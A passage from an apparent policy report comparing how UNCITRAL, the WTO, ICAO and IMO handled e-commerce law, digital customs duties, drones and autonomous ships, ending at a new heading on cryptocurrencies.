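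Suppose a country enforces certain sales only if there is a signed written contract, and a buyer orders by email. If the seller can still open the email a year later, it counts as writing. A typed name might be enough of a signature for a small repeat order between old partners, but probably not for a stranger's first order worth millions. If the law also requires an original, the seller must be able to show that nobody has changed the message. The model law only stops a court from rejecting the message because it is electronic. Whether the contract is valid still depends on ordinary contract law.

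This flexibility means companies cannot be certain beforehand that a court will find their signing method reliable enough. The law also lets states exclude particular situations, which made it easier to accept, though the guide warns that many exclusions would defeat the law's purpose.

### The later texts

The drafters left the model law open to additions, and United Nations guidance promised that UNCITRAL would keep monitoring technical, legal and commercial developments.

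| Text | What it adds | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) | Equal treatment of paper and electronic messages | 88 states (October 2026) |
| Model Law on Electronic Signatures (2001) | Conditions under which a signature method counts as reliable | 40 states (May 2026) |
| Convention on electronic communications in international contracts (2005) | The same principles in treaty form | 19 parties (May 2025) |
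| Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records (2017) | Electronic bills of lading and similar documents | 13 states (June 2026) |

UNCITRAL lists 171 jurisdictions with legislation "based on or influenced by" the 1996 law, but warns that the list is only indicative. Of these jurisdictions, 66 are states, provinces and territories of the United States and Canada, which passed uniform acts influenced by the law. Germany, Japan and Brazil are not on the list, although they too have laws on electronic documents.

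The 2001 law reduces the uncertainty about signatures. It treats a signature as reliable if, for instance, only the signer controlled the means of making it and later alterations are detectable. A company can still try to prove that another method is reliable. UNCITRAL lists 42 jurisdictions with legislation of this kind, including China, India and Mexico.

Members chose a treaty in 2005 partly because older treaties contained their own paper requirements. A model law can help courts interpret such treaties, but states wanted more legal certainty for the 1958 convention on arbitration awards and the 1980 sales convention. The new convention needed only three ratifications, but UNCITRAL dates its entry into force to 1 March 2013, more than seven years after its adoption. The UN's French-language treaty record, *Convention des Nations Unies sur lʼutilisation de communications électroniques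 dans les contrats*, listed 19 parties in May 2025. More states have copied the convention than joined it, with over 30 of those on the list for the 1996 law adopting its substantive provisions in their own legislation.

The 2017 law returns to the problem the maritime committee had worked on. According to UNCITRAL, it covers documents whose holder can claim performance and can transfer the claim by handing over the document, such as bills of lading and promissory notes. As the electronic equivalent of possessing a piece of paper, UNCITRAL chose exclusive control, which requires a reliable method to identify the one record that carries the right and the one person who controls it. UNCITRAL reports that France enacted legislation based on this law in 2024 and China in 2025.

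UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts now overlap, and some provisions of the 1996 law have changed since the 2005 convention. In 2025 the members asked the secretariat to merge them into one text. UNCITRAL (2026) has published a first compilation, which a working group may review later.

### Studying newer technologies

UNCITRAL still studies new technologies before legislating. Its staff produced their taxonomy of digital-economy issues in 2022, and the secretariat has written repeatedly about distributed ledgers, which are shared databases with matching copies held by many parties (a blockchain is the best-known kind). The case for a special law is weaker for ledgers than it was for EDI, because a ledger can be used to satisfy the 2017 law's test of exclusive control. Financial authorities are responsible for regulating the cryptocurrencies that run on such ledgers.

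UNCITRAL moved much faster on automated contracting. It added the subject to its programme in 2021 and adopted a model law in 2024. The law confirms that a contract can be valid even if computer systems made it and nobody reviewed the individual steps. It also covers who is bound by a system's actions, and offers states an optional rule for actions that the person bound could not reasonably have expected.

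Three years is quick for UNCITRAL, but its staff had known about the problem for decades. Their 1991 report warned that automated systems could make a contract that neither side intended, and that nobody might notice until the parties had acted on it. The guide to the 1996 law attributes a computer's messages to the person or company on whose behalf it operates, and the 2005 convention has an article on automated message systems. The drafters in 2024 could start from these two texts.

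The electronic commerce group then worked on a guide to the new law and on default rules for contracts to supply data, according to the meeting list on UNCITRAL's *Working Group IV* page. At the commission's 2026 session, work on online platforms, payments and AI in dispute resolution was still exploratory.

### Would an earlier framework have been better?

Riccardo de Caria, an Italian legal scholar, argued against this approach in a 2017 paper on blockchains and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically). He thought it better to create an international framework in advance than to harmonise divergent national laws later.

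In the United Nations press release *UNCITRAL Adopts Model Law on Electronic Communication in Trade* (1996), officials presented the Model Law as a chance "to prevent disharmony in an area in which no legislation existed". That was nearly true. A few countries had rules on particular aspects of electronic commerce, but none had a general law on it. Lawyers in the United States and Canada finished their uniform acts three years later and could draw on the UN text.

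UNCITRAL adopted its model law on electronic signatures in 2001, after Utah, Germany and the European Union had already legislated on the subject. Fewer than half as many states have followed it as have followed the 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Its late arrival may be one reason, but the 1996 law also contains a signature rule, which some governments may have thought sufficient.

UNCITRAL studied electronic commerce for eight years before it began to draft the 1996 law, and still came before most national legislation. It had to be ahead of the legislatures, but not necessarily early in the life of the technology. This was partly luck, since UNCITRAL could not have known in 1985 that governments would do so little. Companies' private agreements did diverge in the meantime, but companies can replace a contract far more easily than a parliament can replace a statute. If UNCITRAL had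 legislated in 1985, its staff would not yet have compared these agreements and seen where they failed, and its members might have settled for another list of approved machines.

The rules of evidence are a harder case for de Caria. UNCITRAL left them largely to national law, and when drafting began, its working group still thought that trying to unify them might be fruitless. The 1996 law has only a short article on evidence, which stops courts from refusing it merely because it is electronic. Some differences between national laws cause little trouble, and negotiators writing a framework in advance could have spent years on them.

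Bills of lading are his best example. In 1991 the secretariat identified transport documents as the area where the need for legislation seemed to be growing most urgently, and the maritime committee had already shown one way to replace the paper. The 1996 law has two articles on the carriage of goods, which require a "reliable method" of making an electronic message unique but do not explain how to transfer control of it. UNCITRAL did not fully address this until the 2017 law, 26 years after the secretariat's warning. Nine years after its adoption, 13 states have legislation based on the 2017 law, while the 1996 law had influenced legislation in at least 29 at the same age. Paper may have become harder to displace in the meantime, but the subject is also harder in itself, because a trader gains little from an electronic bill of lading until the carrier, the bank and the buyer's country all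 accept it.

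## How the WTO held digital tariffs at a temporary standstill

While UNCITRAL studied electronic commerce, its members could leave their own laws unchanged without harming one another much. Trade ministers had less freedom to wait, because any government could start charging customs duties on downloads while the others were still studying the issue. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) therefore agreed to study electronic commerce and to charge no such duties in the meantime. They kept renewing the promise until March 2026, when they let it lapse without having agreed on what it covered.

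### The 1998 bargain

On 20 May 1998, at a ministerial conference in Geneva, WTO members agreed to continue not charging customs duties on "electronic transmissions". According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), this was their first common position on electronic commerce. The commitment cost them very little, because few products crossed borders digitally.

Ministers ordered the study in the same declaration. That September the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, adopted a Work Programme on Electronic Commerce. The programme required the councils for goods, services and intellectual property to examine how their agreements applied to online trade, and a development committee to examine the effects on poorer countries, including their finances. The General Council kept the question of customs duties for itself and made the programme a standing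 item on its agenda. The WTO was waiting deliberately, since it had authority over tariffs and had assigned specific bodies to report back.

The promise was legally weak. Members adopted it outside the agreements that WTO dispute panels enforce, so no member could bring a case against another for breaking it. They also had to renew it at each ministerial conference, roughly every two years. It lapsed twice, when the conferences in Seattle (1999) and Cancún (2003) collapsed over other matters. Ministers restored it retroactively in 2001, and the General Council did the same in August 2004. No member charged duties during either gap, which supports Jose's view that the difficulty of collecting them probably restrained governments more than the promise did.

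Members' interest in the work programme fell and then recovered. IISD's *Digital Trade and the WTO* (2025) counts 34 submissions between 1998 and 2005, 21 between 2006 and 2015, and 73 between 2016 and 2023. In the middle period, members submitted about two papers a year while streaming and app stores became large businesses. They kept renewing the tariff standstill at successive conferences, but they were hardly watching the technology.

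### What the standstill left undefined

The 1998 texts define electronic commerce but not "electronic transmissions". When somebody pays to download a foreign film, the term could cover the signal alone or both the signal and the film. Nearly all the value is in the film. Jose describes three readings of the term.

| Reading | Main supporters | Could a government charge duty on a downloaded film? | And on foreign data hosting? |
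|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: only the signal | Some developing countries, including Indonesia | Yes, on the film's value | Yes, as far as the promise goes |
| Intermediate: products that once came in physical form | Mostly trade scholars | No | The promise does not apply, and the services agreement governs |
| Broad: the signal and everything it carries | The EU, Japan, Canada, Chile and others | No | No |

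Members also left open whether a digital product is a good or a service, and the WTO has separate agreements for the two. Under the goods agreement, members accept ceilings on their tariffs, product by product. Under the services agreement, each member chooses which sectors to open to foreign suppliers and on what terms, and many developing countries have opened few sectors to suppliers who work from abroad. Some of them feared that a broad promise on duties would count as a promise to open markets they had deliberately kept closed. The EU has long held that services do not attract customs duties. It is also unclear whether customs officers could charge a duty on digital products at a border. If governments had to collect it from sales inside the country, it might be an internal tax, which the promise did not cover.

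The standstill let members leave these disagreements unresolved. Since nobody charged a duty, no exporter had one to complain about, and no government had to defend its interpretation. Indonesia came closest to forcing a decision. In 2018 it created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods sent electronically, with a rate of zero. It maintained that it was entitled to tax the content, but because it collected nothing, other members did not have to settle whether it was right. In 2025 it agreed with the United States to remove the heading.

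Postponing the definition of "electronic transmissions" made it harder to agree on. In 1998 members could have argued about a small trade in software and music. They did not commit to focused talks on scope until 2022. By then any definition would affect streaming, data hosting and much else, and most members knew whether they were net buyers or sellers.

### The argument over lost revenue

Governments used to collect duty on books and films that arrived on paper or disc, but they collect nothing when the same products arrive as downloads. Jose traces the worry about this partly to a 2019 paper that Rashmi Banga wrote for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Developing countries feel the loss most because they rely more on customs duties than rich countries do. Jose says the loss consists less of duties that governments once collected than of money that some of them would like to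 raise from digital services supplied from abroad.

Jose contrasts this with studies including 2019 papers from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank. Using economic models with different assumptions, these studies find that duties would raise little revenue and that the damage to the economy would probably outweigh it. Duties would raise prices for consumers and costs for local firms that rely on digital inputs, which could reduce revenue from other taxes. A consumption tax on domestic and foreign suppliers alike would raise money more efficiently.

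Much of the disagreement is about the effects of introducing a digital duty. Revenue estimates that apply a tariff to existing trade leave out the customers who would stop buying and the cost of collection. Customs officers would have to decide what the product is, what it is worth, when it was imported and which country it came from. Supporters of duties reply that many developing countries have weak tax systems and find customs duties easier to collect than the consumption taxes economists recommend. These countries also want to shelter young digital firms, and few can afford the subsidies that rich countries use.

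Economists could not estimate how much revenue the standstill cost governments because WTO members had not defined what it covered. On the narrow reading, governments were always free to tax a film delivered online, so the standstill cost them almost nothing and practical obstacles explain the missing revenue. On the broad reading, it cost them every duty they might have charged on digital imports.

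### Yaoundé

Renewing the moratorium was a formality for years. In 2022, however, India, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal, and members agreed to it only after adding an expiry date. They renewed the moratorium again in 2024 despite strong opposition from India, South Africa and Indonesia, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *WTO Extends E-Commerce Tariff Moratorium as Broader Negotiations Continue*. This time the moratorium and the work programme would both expire at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

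Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in the last week of March 2026. The United States and a group of co-sponsors proposed a permanent ban on duties that included the broad definition. Brazil and the African, Caribbean and Pacific group each proposed to extend the promise until the following conference and continue the study. The United States then lowered its demand to an extension until the end of 2030, and India and South Africa stopped insisting that the promise expire. The talks still ended without a deal early on Monday 30 March.

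The US trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (USTR, 2026) says that 164 of the 166 members had agreed to the 2030 date and that Brazil and Turkey blocked it. Critics blame the United States. *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (Goh, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, cites unnamed delegates from Africa, Asia and South America. They said the United States had built its agenda around a permanent ban, tied progress on other subjects to it, and apparently told African governments that their trade preferences depended on accepting it. According to Goh, Brazil objected that the extension broke with the habit of two-year renewals, that nobody had defined a transmission, and that a long promise would limit developing countries' freedom to make digital policy.

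Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, but they are compatible. Brazil and Turkey refused the final offer, and the United States had refused the two-year renewal that they would have accepted. The Brussels think tank Bruegel reports that the United States would not agree to a plan for reforming the WTO without a longer extension. The length of the extension may not have been the real obstacle, though. The German broadcaster DW reports that Brazil also offered four years with a review halfway, which would have run to about March 2030, nine months short of the American date. Bruegel thinks frustration over stalled farm talks best explains Brazil's position. Some developing countries had also linked the promise to a separate moratorium that shielded governments from certain intellectual property complaints, and that moratorium lapsed too.

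The promise expired on 30 March 2026, though some sources give 31 March. On 29 March the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told delegations that it would run out at the end of the month. But under the 2024 decision, which eTrade for all's *WTO e-commerce Moratorium* reproduces, the 31 March date applied only if the conference came later. The conference closed on 30 March without a renewal, and in the Reuters report that ran as The Star's *WTO talks hit deadlock on eCommerce duties* (2026), Okonjo-Iweala said that the promise had expired.

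### In Geneva since March

Ministers sent the matter back to the General Council. At its meeting on 6 and 7 May, Turkey dropped its opposition to a temporary extension but Brazil did not, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). The US ambassador, Joseph Barloon, then withdrew the American offer. In his statement, *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026), he pointed out that the WTO no longer had a work programme on electronic commerce either, and said the programme had never achieved its purpose. The Council met again in July and October, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the October meeting produced no decision on the promise.

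From 8 May, a smaller group of 23 members, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and Mexico, promised not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions or their content. In July, Jose still wrote of duties as something countries might eventually introduce. She did not expect them to move quickly, because they would first have to solve all the practical problems of collection.

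### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

A larger group of about 90 members had prepared a more durable replacement. In 2024, after five years of talks on general rules for digital trade, they concluded an Agreement on Electronic Commerce. Its rules are meant to make cross-border transactions cheaper and more trustworthy, and they cover electronic contracts and signatures, on which UNCITRAL had already produced model laws. Article 11 commits the parties not to charge one another customs duties on electronic transmissions, including both the signal and its content. The parties expect this commitment to be permanent.

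By June 2026, 73 members supported the E-Commerce Agreement. They wanted to add it to the WTO's rulebook, which requires the consent of every member, including those it would not bind. Objectors blocked this twice, according to AL24 News' *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules*. On 28 March 2026, during the Yaoundé conference, a group now numbering 67 members therefore adopted interim arrangements to apply the agreement among themselves while still seeking its addition to the rulebook. The agreement enters into force 30 days after the 45th member deposits its acceptance. In eTrade for all's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*, Singapore's ambassador calls the mid-2027 target "ambitious but feasible". Switzerland, for example, only opened its public consultation in October 2026 and will close it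 on 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026), a post on a Swiss law blog.

WTO members outside the e-commerce agreement dispute the group's use of WTO resources. In Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), the trade journalist Peter Ungphakorn describes a long debate in the General Council in July. Pakistan did not object to the agreement's content, but said members had never approved the WTO staff's help or the Director-General's role in holding the ratifications. India asked on what institutional basis the arrangements were operating. The United States, which has not joined, said the deal was "not a WTO agreement". Director-General Okonjo-Iweala replied that WTO rules did not prevent her from acting. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the United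 States repeated its complaint in October and the EU defended her.

Supporters say the agreement would add $8.7 trillion to world output by 2040, a figure that PortCalls' *WTO members adopt e-commerce rules pathway* repeats. The projection covers the whole agreement and assumes that every WTO member joins, so it can't be used to estimate the value of the ban on duties alone.

### A promise with no exit

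Members agreed to the standstill easily because they only had to keep doing what they already did. It lasted so long partly for the same reason, and partly because exporters of digital products came to rely on it. By 2026 the International Chamber of Commerce was urging delegates to renew it before states taxed digital services, and Barloon cited support from industries around the world. No comparable lobby pushed to end it. No government had a working system for collecting the duties, and the revenue that finance ministries hoped for was hypothetical. The pause was neutral on paper, so in practice it favoured the countries whose firms sold digital products.

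In 1998, ministers did not say what the work programme had to establish or what would follow once it had. At each conference, members could renew the promise not to impose digital duties or let it lapse, without drawing any conclusion from the programme. Renewal became a bargaining tool, since even a government that cared little about digital duties could withhold its consent to get progress on other issues. This worked better the more other members valued the promise.

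Once the moratorium on digital tariffs had an expiry date, a single member could end it by withholding consent to an extension, as well as block any new rule. Members had tied the work programme to the same date, so they lost their forum for studying the question when they most disagreed about it. Restoring either now requires a new consensus.

Rules on digital duties have moved into separate deals. The United States has sought commitments from trading partners under the threat of higher tariffs on other goods, and several have accepted a permanent ban on digital duties, broadly defined. The deals have different members and allow different exceptions, so small firms and poorer governments will find them hardest to follow. Members of some deals also have to settle questions that WTO members put off. For example, the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area limits duty-free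 treatment to digital products that originate in its member states, so those states have to decide where a piece of software comes from.

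## How aviation and shipping bodies used guidance and trial codes for drones and autonomous ships

The WTO's standstill let digital products through untaxed while members studied them, but aviation officials started with a ban in place. The treaty that founded ICAO barred pilotless aircraft from flying over another country without its permission, so ICAO could study drones for years while unauthorized cross-border flights remained illegal. Shipping had no such ban, but its safety treaties were written on the assumption that ships had crews, which had a similar but weaker effect.

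### Article 8

Under Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, no pilotless aircraft may fly over a member state "without special authorization by that State", or outside the terms which that state sets. Members must also control pilotless flights so that they do not endanger civil aircraft. A 1929 protocol had already added a very similar ban to the aviation treaty signed in Paris in 1919. The drafters in 1944 were probably thinking of missiles, according to CANSO's *Still going strong* (2019), an article from a trade body for air traffic services, but the wording also covers drones steered from the ground, because no pilot is on board. When a British peer asked in 1997 what limits applied to flying pilotless aircraft in other countries' airspace, the minister answered by quoting Article 8 (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 27 January 1997 vol 577 c73WA*, 1997).

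A restrictive default changes the result of the two-period model. Article 8 let each government turn away any drone it distrusted, which kept early harm from international flights small. But a ban also stops useful flights, so waiting causes some loss even if the technology proves harmless. Suppose the ban prevents all early harm but causes a loss of 10 from missed flights, and a rule causes a loss of 40 whether the body writes it now or later. The expected loss from waiting is then 10 + 40p, against 40 for acting now, so waiting is better while p is below three quarters. In the model's first example, with no ban and early harm of 20, the threshold was two thirds. The advantage of a ban shrinks as demand for flights grows, because the ban stops more of them.

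Article 8 also gave drone manufacturers and operators a reason to push for standards. Until ICAO agreed on common rules, a company that wanted to fly drones abroad had to ask each government separately for permission. Companies that face a future restriction, by contrast, often gain when another round of study delays the rules.

The ban did not cover flights inside a single country, where most drones fly. Governments were free to handle those as they liked.

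### A decision not to write standards yet

On 12 April 2005 the Air Navigation Commission, the expert body that reviews ICAO's draft standards, asked the secretariat to consult selected states and organisations. According to ICAO's *Progress Report on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Work* (2007), the commission wanted to know what civil drones were doing, or would soon be doing, on international routes, how authorities granted them special permission, and how to protect airliners from government drones. ICAO deals with civil aviation, so military drones concerned it only as a hazard to other aircraft.

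Officials, manufacturers and airspace users met in Montreal on 23 and 24 May 2006 to work out what role ICAO should play in regulating drones. They agreed that drones would eventually need a wide range of technical specifications, but that only some of these belonged in ICAO standards and ICAO was not the best body to lead on the rest. They wanted it to act as a focal point and keep terms, strategies and principles consistent. Some participants wanted ICAO to do more. Frank Hofmann, who represented an international council of private pilots' associations, argued that only "strict certification and operational standards" could reduce the risks of mixing drones with crewed aircraft, according to the American association AOPA.

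Participants at a second meeting, in Palm Coast, Florida, on 11 and 12 January 2007, favored waiting. They saw "no specific need for new ICAO SARPs at this early stage" (SARPs are ICAO's standards and recommended practices). Two industry standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, were already writing technical specifications and coordinating their work.

They did have a plan for reaching binding rules later. ICAO would coordinate a non-binding guidance document, and national regulators would base their own rules on it. As those rules matured, states could propose adding them to the guidance, which would eventually give members a basis for agreeing on standards. Vince Galotti, head of ICAO's air traffic management section, told a Canadian conference that his staff would use the strategy document "as our bible so to speak", FlightGlobal reported. The plan avoided the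 circularity of the ripeness criterion because it would give regulators a common starting point before they had much practice.

ICAO's staff expected that drones would one day need standards to share controlled airspace with other traffic, but saw neither urgency nor a clear basis for writing them. They would give ICAO's drafting panels no work on drones "until a need is clearly identified", and set up a study group to help them follow the subject and develop a regulatory framework. The delay was deliberate and doesn't seem to have come from deadlock, since ICAO's account mentions no proposed standard that members had blocked.

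### From a circular to binding standards

The group's work led to ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2011), known as Circular 328. The circular set out ICAO's emerging view of how drones might join other traffic and how they differ from crewed aircraft. ICAO also asked states to share their experience, as Peter van Blyenburgh noted on a drone industry website when the circular came out.

In 2012 ICAO's Council added an appendix on drones to Annex 2 of the Chicago Convention, which contains the rules of the air. Under the appendix, a drone on an international flight needed permission from the state where it took off and from every state it crossed, and states could give that permission through standing agreements. This was mostly a procedure for applying Article 8 of the convention. The appendix also required the aircraft, its operator and its remote pilot to have official approval,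 but ICAO had no detailed standards for these approvals yet, so national authorities had to set their own.

By 2014 the need that the staff had wanted to see was clear enough, and the Air Navigation Commission replaced the study group with a full panel, which could draft standards. In 2015 ICAO published a long manual on remotely piloted aircraft. The panel then worked through the subject one part at a time.

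- **Radio links**: Standards for the link between pilot and aircraft took effect in July 2021, according to the UN telecommunications agency, ITU. They cover ground and satellite connections and require protection against, for instance, somebody else taking control.
- **Airworthiness**: The Council adopted certification requirements for remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters and for the ground stations that control them, as Freight News reported.
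- **Operators**: Annex 6 Part IV requires companies to hold a certificate much like an airline's. The Council adopted it on 18 March 2024 and it became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*, a bookseller's entry for the text.

ICAO said in 2024 that these and the rules on pilots' licences put in place the "basic building blocks" for international drone flights. Consultation took up much of the time. About 15 ICAO panels and other expert groups commented on the operating standards in eight rounds of coordination, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*.

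The standards cover only flights in controlled airspace and at controlled airports, where air traffic controllers manage the traffic. Even for these flights, Unmanned Airspace reports that ICAO is still finalising provisions on how drones should detect and avoid other aircraft, on procedures for the control link, and on fitting drones into air traffic management and airport operations. The standards also leave Article 8 in force, so a company with every certificate still needs permission from each country it overflies, though that country now has an agreed way of judging whether the aircraft, pilot and operator are fit to fly.

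At the end of October 2026, ICAO's Legal Committee confirmed that ICAO should keep working on how the convention applies to aircraft with no pilot on board, partly to avoid fragmented national rules (Thome, 2026, *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*).

### Small drones and national law

ICAO wrote binding standards for the drones that most resemble airliners and left the far more numerous small ones to national law. Under the Chicago Convention, members must recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. One reason for the split is that a cargo drone crossing several countries needs that recognition, while a roof inspector's quadcopter seldom leaves the country, and if its owner flies it badly, the people at risk are mostly local. Another reason is that certificates designed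 for aircraft makers and airlines would cost far more than most small drones are worth.

National regulators therefore wrote their own rules, well before ICAO finished. In the United States, companies at first needed individual exemptions to fly drones commercially. The Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rule replaced most of these in August 2016. It allows commercial flights with drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), normally within the pilot's sight and below 400 feet (about 120 metres). The pilot has to pass a knowledge test, but the drone needs no airworthiness certificate. Operators can apply for waivers of some of these limits.

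The European Union's 2019 rules, most of which applied from the end of 2020, sort drone flights by risk. Flights in the "open" category need no prior permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg and stay within sight and below 120 metres. Operators in the "specific" category normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and follows the methods used to regulate crewed aviation.

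The American and European limits on weight, height and line of sight are almost the same, although no binding international standard required either regulator to choose them. This is some evidence that leaving small drones to national law did not produce the fragmentation that people feared. But the two systems differ on much else, and a US certificate does not entitle its holder to fly in Europe.

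ICAO continued to follow small drones. OpenGov Asia reported that it asked industry in 2017 and again in 2018 for ideas on managing low-altitude traffic, to expand its guidance. A 2018 ICAO paper for the Asia-Pacific region mentions that regional staff had asked headquarters to clarify a request for ICAO to coordinate its drone work with the International Organization for Standardization. In 2020 ICAO published model regulations after its staff compared existing national rules. The regulations resemble a UNCITRAL model law. They came four years after Part 107 and were most useful to governments that had not yet written their own rules.

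Drone sightings closed Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, for much of 19 to 21 December 2018. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, which affected roughly 140,000 passengers. The police never identified an operator.

Most of the rules were already on their way when Gatwick closed. The EU's aviation agency had published its draft in February 2018. ICAO's panel had been writing standards since 2014, but these were for certified aircraft and would not have affected anyone who deliberately flew a small drone at an airport. Britain had already made it a crime in July 2018 to fly drones within a kilometre of an airport. After Gatwick, the British government widened the zone to roughly five kilometres, and in 2021 Parliament gave the police more powers over drones. Airports also bought equipment to detect them. The incident mainly exposed a problem of enforcement, which an earlier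 international standard would have done little to solve.

### Checking the shipping treaties clause by clause

IMO's members discussed autonomous ships as early as 1964, the chair of its Maritime Safety Committee, Mayte Medina, said at an IMO symposium. They took up the subject systematically in June 2017, when the committee ordered a "scoping exercise" to find out how autonomous ships could fit into existing IMO instruments, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 98th session, 7-16 June 2017* (2017).

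Delegates read the treaties and codes on ship safety, collisions, crew training, search and rescue, and other matters, and sorted the provisions into four groups.

- The provision applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- It applies and needs no change.
- It applies and does not stop them, but may need amending or clarifying.
- It does not apply to them at all.

They considered four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with some automated systems to a ship that runs itself. For each provision, they then noted whether IMO could deal with the problem by interpreting the existing text, amending it or writing something new.

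The exercise finished in May 2021, about a year later than planned. IMO (2021) reported that some of the most basic terms in maritime law caused the most trouble. It was unclear what "master", "crew" and "responsible person" mean on a ship with nobody aboard, and whether a remote operator on land is a seafarer. Other provisions assumed that people on the ship could hear an alarm on the bridge, fight a fire or secure loose cargo. The same gaps ran through several treaties, so the committee preferred a single new code to many separate amendments. IMO's committees on legal matters and on port formalities reviewed their own treaties, finishing in July 2021 and May 2022 according to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*.

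As a way of waiting, this review had an advantage over an open-ended study programme such as the WTO's, because members had a finite list of texts to read and finished with a list of clauses to change. They learned little from it about how safe the ships were, though. That evidence had to come from trials, for which the committee approved interim guidelines in June 2019. Norway, South Korea, Japan and China have all run successful trials, according to *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a set of slides by Batista, an IMO technical officer.

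### A voluntary code and a planned binding one

In April 2022 the committee approved a plan to adopt a voluntary code in the second half of 2024, learn from its use, and have a binding code in force on 1 January 2028, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 105), 20-29 April 2022* (2022). In May 2024 the committee postponed adoption of the voluntary code to May 2025, as Marine Link (2024) reported, and that December it postponed it again, to May 2026.

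They kept to the last date, and the voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), members expect to adopt the binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. In April 2022 the binding code was expected to take effect in five years and eight months, and when members adopted the voluntary code, the expected wait was still five years and seven months.

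The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. It includes ships with people on board if their key functions are remote or autonomous, and it supplements the existing safety treaty. Some parts prescribe particular measures, while others set goals and let shipbuilders choose how to meet them. A master remains responsible for the ship at all times but need not be aboard. The shipping news site gCaptain warns against reading adoption as a "green light" for fleets of crewless ships. It sees the main change as a shift away from experimental approvals and special arrangements with individual flag states (the countries where ships are registered).

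The next step is an experience-building phase, a set period in which states and companies use the voluntary code and report what happens. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee agreed to hold this phase, but that its working group ran out of time in May 2026 to discuss how it would work. Members postponed that discussion to the committee's December 2026 session, which is also due to produce a reporting template and plans for a data repository. States have been free to apply the code since July, but they have no agreed way of reporting the results.

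South Korea suggested gathering experience with the code in three stages, modelled on an earlier phase for the treaty on ships' ballast water. Japan wanted a standard feedback form, and One Sea, an industry alliance, asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. Other delegations worried that reporting would overburden developing countries, some of which have few officials who can oversee autonomous ships. Drafting of the binding code is due in 2028, so members will have a year or two of reports from what IMO describes as a limited number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships.

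Members also left some unsettled questions to the phase, including how far a control room on land can stand in for a ship's bridge. The code lets a flag state treat the two as directly associated, but one delegation thought nobody had enough experience to decide this. Detailed training standards for remote operators will also have to wait, as will a Saudi proposal on how people and automated systems should work together. It is reasonable to try to learn these things from use. But the Cook Islands also asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers who lose their jobs, especially those from developing countries, and ship reports are unlikely to settle that.

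Several delegations called the 2030 and 2032 dates unrealistic and suggested that the binding code enter into force in 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, with the option of revisiting it later. One view in the committee was that the target date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

### The two routes compared

| | Drones at ICAO | Autonomous ships at IMO |
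|---|---|---|
| Formal work begins | 2005 | 2017 |
| First guidance | 2011 circular | 2019 guidelines for trials |
| First binding text | 2012, mainly on permission to fly | Planned for 2030 |
| Detailed operating rules apply | November 2026, for certified drones on international flights | July 2026 (voluntary), January 2032 (binding, planned) |
| Feedback from users | Reports from states, national rules and industry groups, with no set period | A set phase with common reporting, not yet designed |
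| Legal force | Binding, but states may notify differences; model regulations for small drones | Voluntary until the binding code enters into force |

ICAO took about 21 years from its first consultation to operating standards that states must apply, and IMO will take 15 if it keeps to its plan. This comparison slightly overstates IMO's relative speed, because civil drones were still rare when ICAO began in 2005, whereas shipping companies were already developing autonomous vessels when IMO began in 2017. ICAO also had less reason to hurry, since Article 8 let any two countries arrange flights between themselves.

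ICAO's feedback was less organised but probably richer. While its panel worked, national regulators were approving large numbers of drone flights and learning which conditions people could meet. Much of this experience was with small drones, however, so it is weak evidence of how a large one will behave in traffic with airliners. IMO's phase should give members reports they can compare, provided enough shipowners use the code. Owners whose flag states already grant exemptions may see little point in meeting extra requirements, and those who volunteer may be the most careful, which would make the code look better than it is.

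A trial code can also be hard to abandon. Ships last for decades, and an owner who builds one to the voluntary code will resist a binding code that requires a costly refit. The earlier the reports arrive, the fewer such ships will exist when members decide what to change. ICAO's members could revise a circular fairly easily, since nobody had built an aircraft to comply with it.

The difference in legal force matters most when a drone or ship arrives in another country. ICAO members must accept foreign certificates that meet the minimum standards, but they can still refuse entry under Article 8. Countries have no such duty to recognize certificates issued under the voluntary shipping code. During the May 2026 session, one delegation reiterated that it would regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its own waters. Until the binding code takes effect, owners will have to check with each port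 whether their ships may enter.

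## How financial standard-setters watched cryptocurrencies through indicators

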